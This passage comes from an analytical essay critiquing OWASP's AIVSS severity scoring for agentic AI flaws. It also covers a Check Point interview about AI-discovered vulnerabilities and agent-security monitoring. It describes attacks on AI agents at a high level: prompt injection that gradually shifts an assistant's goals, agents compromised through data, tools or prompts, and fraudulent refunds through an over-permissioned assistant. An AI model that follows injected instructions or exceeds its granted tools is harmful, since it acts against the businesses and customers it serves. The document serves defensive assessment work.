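Version 0.5 rated none of the ten examples Critical, while version 0.8 rates seven Critical and three High. High scores are expected because the examples are deliberately serious and have no defences in place. Still, a system that rates nearly everything as urgent won't be much help to a security team that already has too many urgent flaws.

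The supply chain example also shows how much the ratings depend on judgement. In version 0.5, OWASP gave the agent a total of 1.0 in one passage and 2.0 in another. In version 0.8, the total for almost the same scenario is 6.5. OWASP had replaced planning with reliance on natural language in the list of characteristics, but both score 0 in this example, so the change doesn't explain the difference. Giguere criticised CVSS because analysts disagree about scores, and with AIVSS they have to make ten judgements in addition to the CVSS ones.

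### Arithmetic on ordinal ratings

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank findings without measuring the distance between them. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores across findings, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are Critical. It still wants them to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2, because it crosses from Medium to High.

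The warning concerns the final scores, but the ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1 that go into them are also ordinal. Adding these ratings assumes that full autonomy is exactly as bad as full opacity, or as two characteristics rated 0.5 each. Using the severity bands doesn't avoid the problem. Under active attack and without mitigation, a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 gets 6.8 (Medium) if the factor sum is 3.5 and 7.0 (High) if it is 4.0. That difference could depend only on whether the agent's logs are complete or patchy.

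An AIVSS score can also fall only slightly when safeguards would prevent most of the harm. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 in the refund assistant. The assistant might get full marks for autonomy, tools, natural language and unpredictability, and half marks for context, opacity and memory, giving a factor sum of 5.5 and an AIVSS score of 7.8. The shop then has a person approve every refund, which cuts autonomy to 0, and restricts the tools to the verified customer's own orders, which cuts tools to 0.5. Together these changes would stop most fraudulent refunds, but the score only falls to 7.0 and stays High.

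An assessor could lower the score further by crediting the changes as mitigation. The CVSS score might also fall, because OWASP wants assessors to rate damage to other systems by everything the agent can reach. But the same restriction would then count two or three times. OWASP is also working on a decision tree, in which a team would answer questions to reach a course of action. This seems better suited to such ratings than more arithmetic.

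The most useful part of version 0.8 is its advice on reading a score. When the agent adds more points than the flaw itself had, OWASP recommends restricting the agent before working on a patch. This means reducing the agent's autonomy, limiting its tools, shortening its memory and having people supervise it more closely. In OWASP's example, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goals through prompt injection, which scores 2.1 under CVSS and 7.1 under AIVSS. The advice makes particular sense there because nobody has a complete patch for prompt injection. It also resembles OWASP's advice for excessive agency, and a team could follow it without calculating a score.

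### Defence in depth at Check Point

Check Point announced in September 2025 that it was buying Lakera. Jackson interviewed Giguere for CMOtech in June 2026, mainly about Claude Mythos, then a new Anthropic model that could find software vulnerabilities without human supervision. Anthropic had reported that a scan of a thousand open-source projects found more than 23,000 weaknesses, including 6,200 of high or critical severity.

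Customers had been asking Giguere whether Mythos made their existing protections useless. He told Jackson that it didn't, and that "the fundamentals of defense in depth will protect you". Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others.

Giguere thought companies would have to fix flaws faster. He had worked in vulnerability detection when exploiting or repairing a flaw could take hundreds of days, or even years, and he wondered which of his own bugs from 20 years ago Anthropic's Mythos model might find. He wanted a culture of really finding and fixing vulnerabilities instead of "theater", a criticism he also made of patching by CVSS score. He also recommended Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, for finding flaws.

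Some of the strongest advice in the article is Jackson's paraphrase of Giguere, which says that fixing the easy issues must give way to "no-stone-left-unturned rigour". In the direct quotation that follows, Giguere says only that the threats that matter "will matter that much more". This is compatible with setting priorities, which a team facing thousands of new findings would have to do anyway.

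The interview is about flaws that AI can find in any software, and Giguere doesn't mention prompt injection or agents' permissions. But it is relevant to OWASP's scoring formula, which gives a flaw with a published exploit nearly the same multiplier as one under attack, because AI systems can quickly turn a description into a working attack. If models can also discover the flaws, it is harder to justify giving a much lower multiplier to those with no known exploit.

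### The June 2026 webinar and the move towards permissions

Three days after the interview appeared, Giguere was due to host a 45-minute webinar on agent security. The speaker was to be Sam Watts, his former Lakera colleague and now a senior product manager at Check Point. Check Point's announcement, *READY OR NOT* (2026), warns that anyone in a company can now set up agents in minutes and connect them to real systems, faster than security teams can track them. An attacker could compromise an agent through the data it reads, the tools it uses or the prompts it receives.

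The session was to cover visibility, posture assessment and runtime enforcement. In the shop, visibility would mean discovering that the marketing team had built its own agent and connected it to the orders database. Posture assessment would mean checking how that agent is set up and what it can access, and runtime enforcement would mean blocking a forbidden action as the agent attempts it. The session description is company text, and without a recording it can't be treated as Giguere's own advice.

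The companies' emphasis changed. In July 2025, Lakera's agenda started with threats such as prompt injection and ended with a filter for prompts and outputs. By June 2026, prompts were one of three routes into an agent, and Check Point was promising to find agents, check them and control what they do. The new programme emphasises monitoring but leaves permissions mostly implicit in posture assessment.

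Giguere's own words give less evidence of a change. In August 2025 he was already writing about agents that act on a misunderstanding, and one of his four defences limited their actions. The AIVSS post built on this by counting autonomy and tools towards a score. The 2026 interview covered neither subject, so it can't show that he had moved on from prompts to permissions.

In line with the webinar, OWASP's 2026 list moved excessive agency up to third place. This fits Infosecurity Magazine's report that practitioners thought the threat had grown considerably. The list came out in August, after both the AIVSS post and the webinar, so neither can have been a response to the new ranking. In OWASP's press release, Michael Bargury of Zenity concludes that the job is to limit what a fooled agent can reach before it acts. This closely resembles the advice in AIVSS, but Bargury is one of that project's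 leaders, so the two are not independent.

Prompt injection stayed at the top of the list even as excessive agency rose. In a December 2025 OWASP survey, contributors to AIVSS ranked access control violations as the most severe risk to agents, closely followed by unsafe control of critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. OWASP's worked examples, however, put goal manipulation last under both formulas, partly because its CVSS score is based on a complex attack that does little direct harm, though OWASP notes in version 0.5 that very basic manipulation sometimes works.
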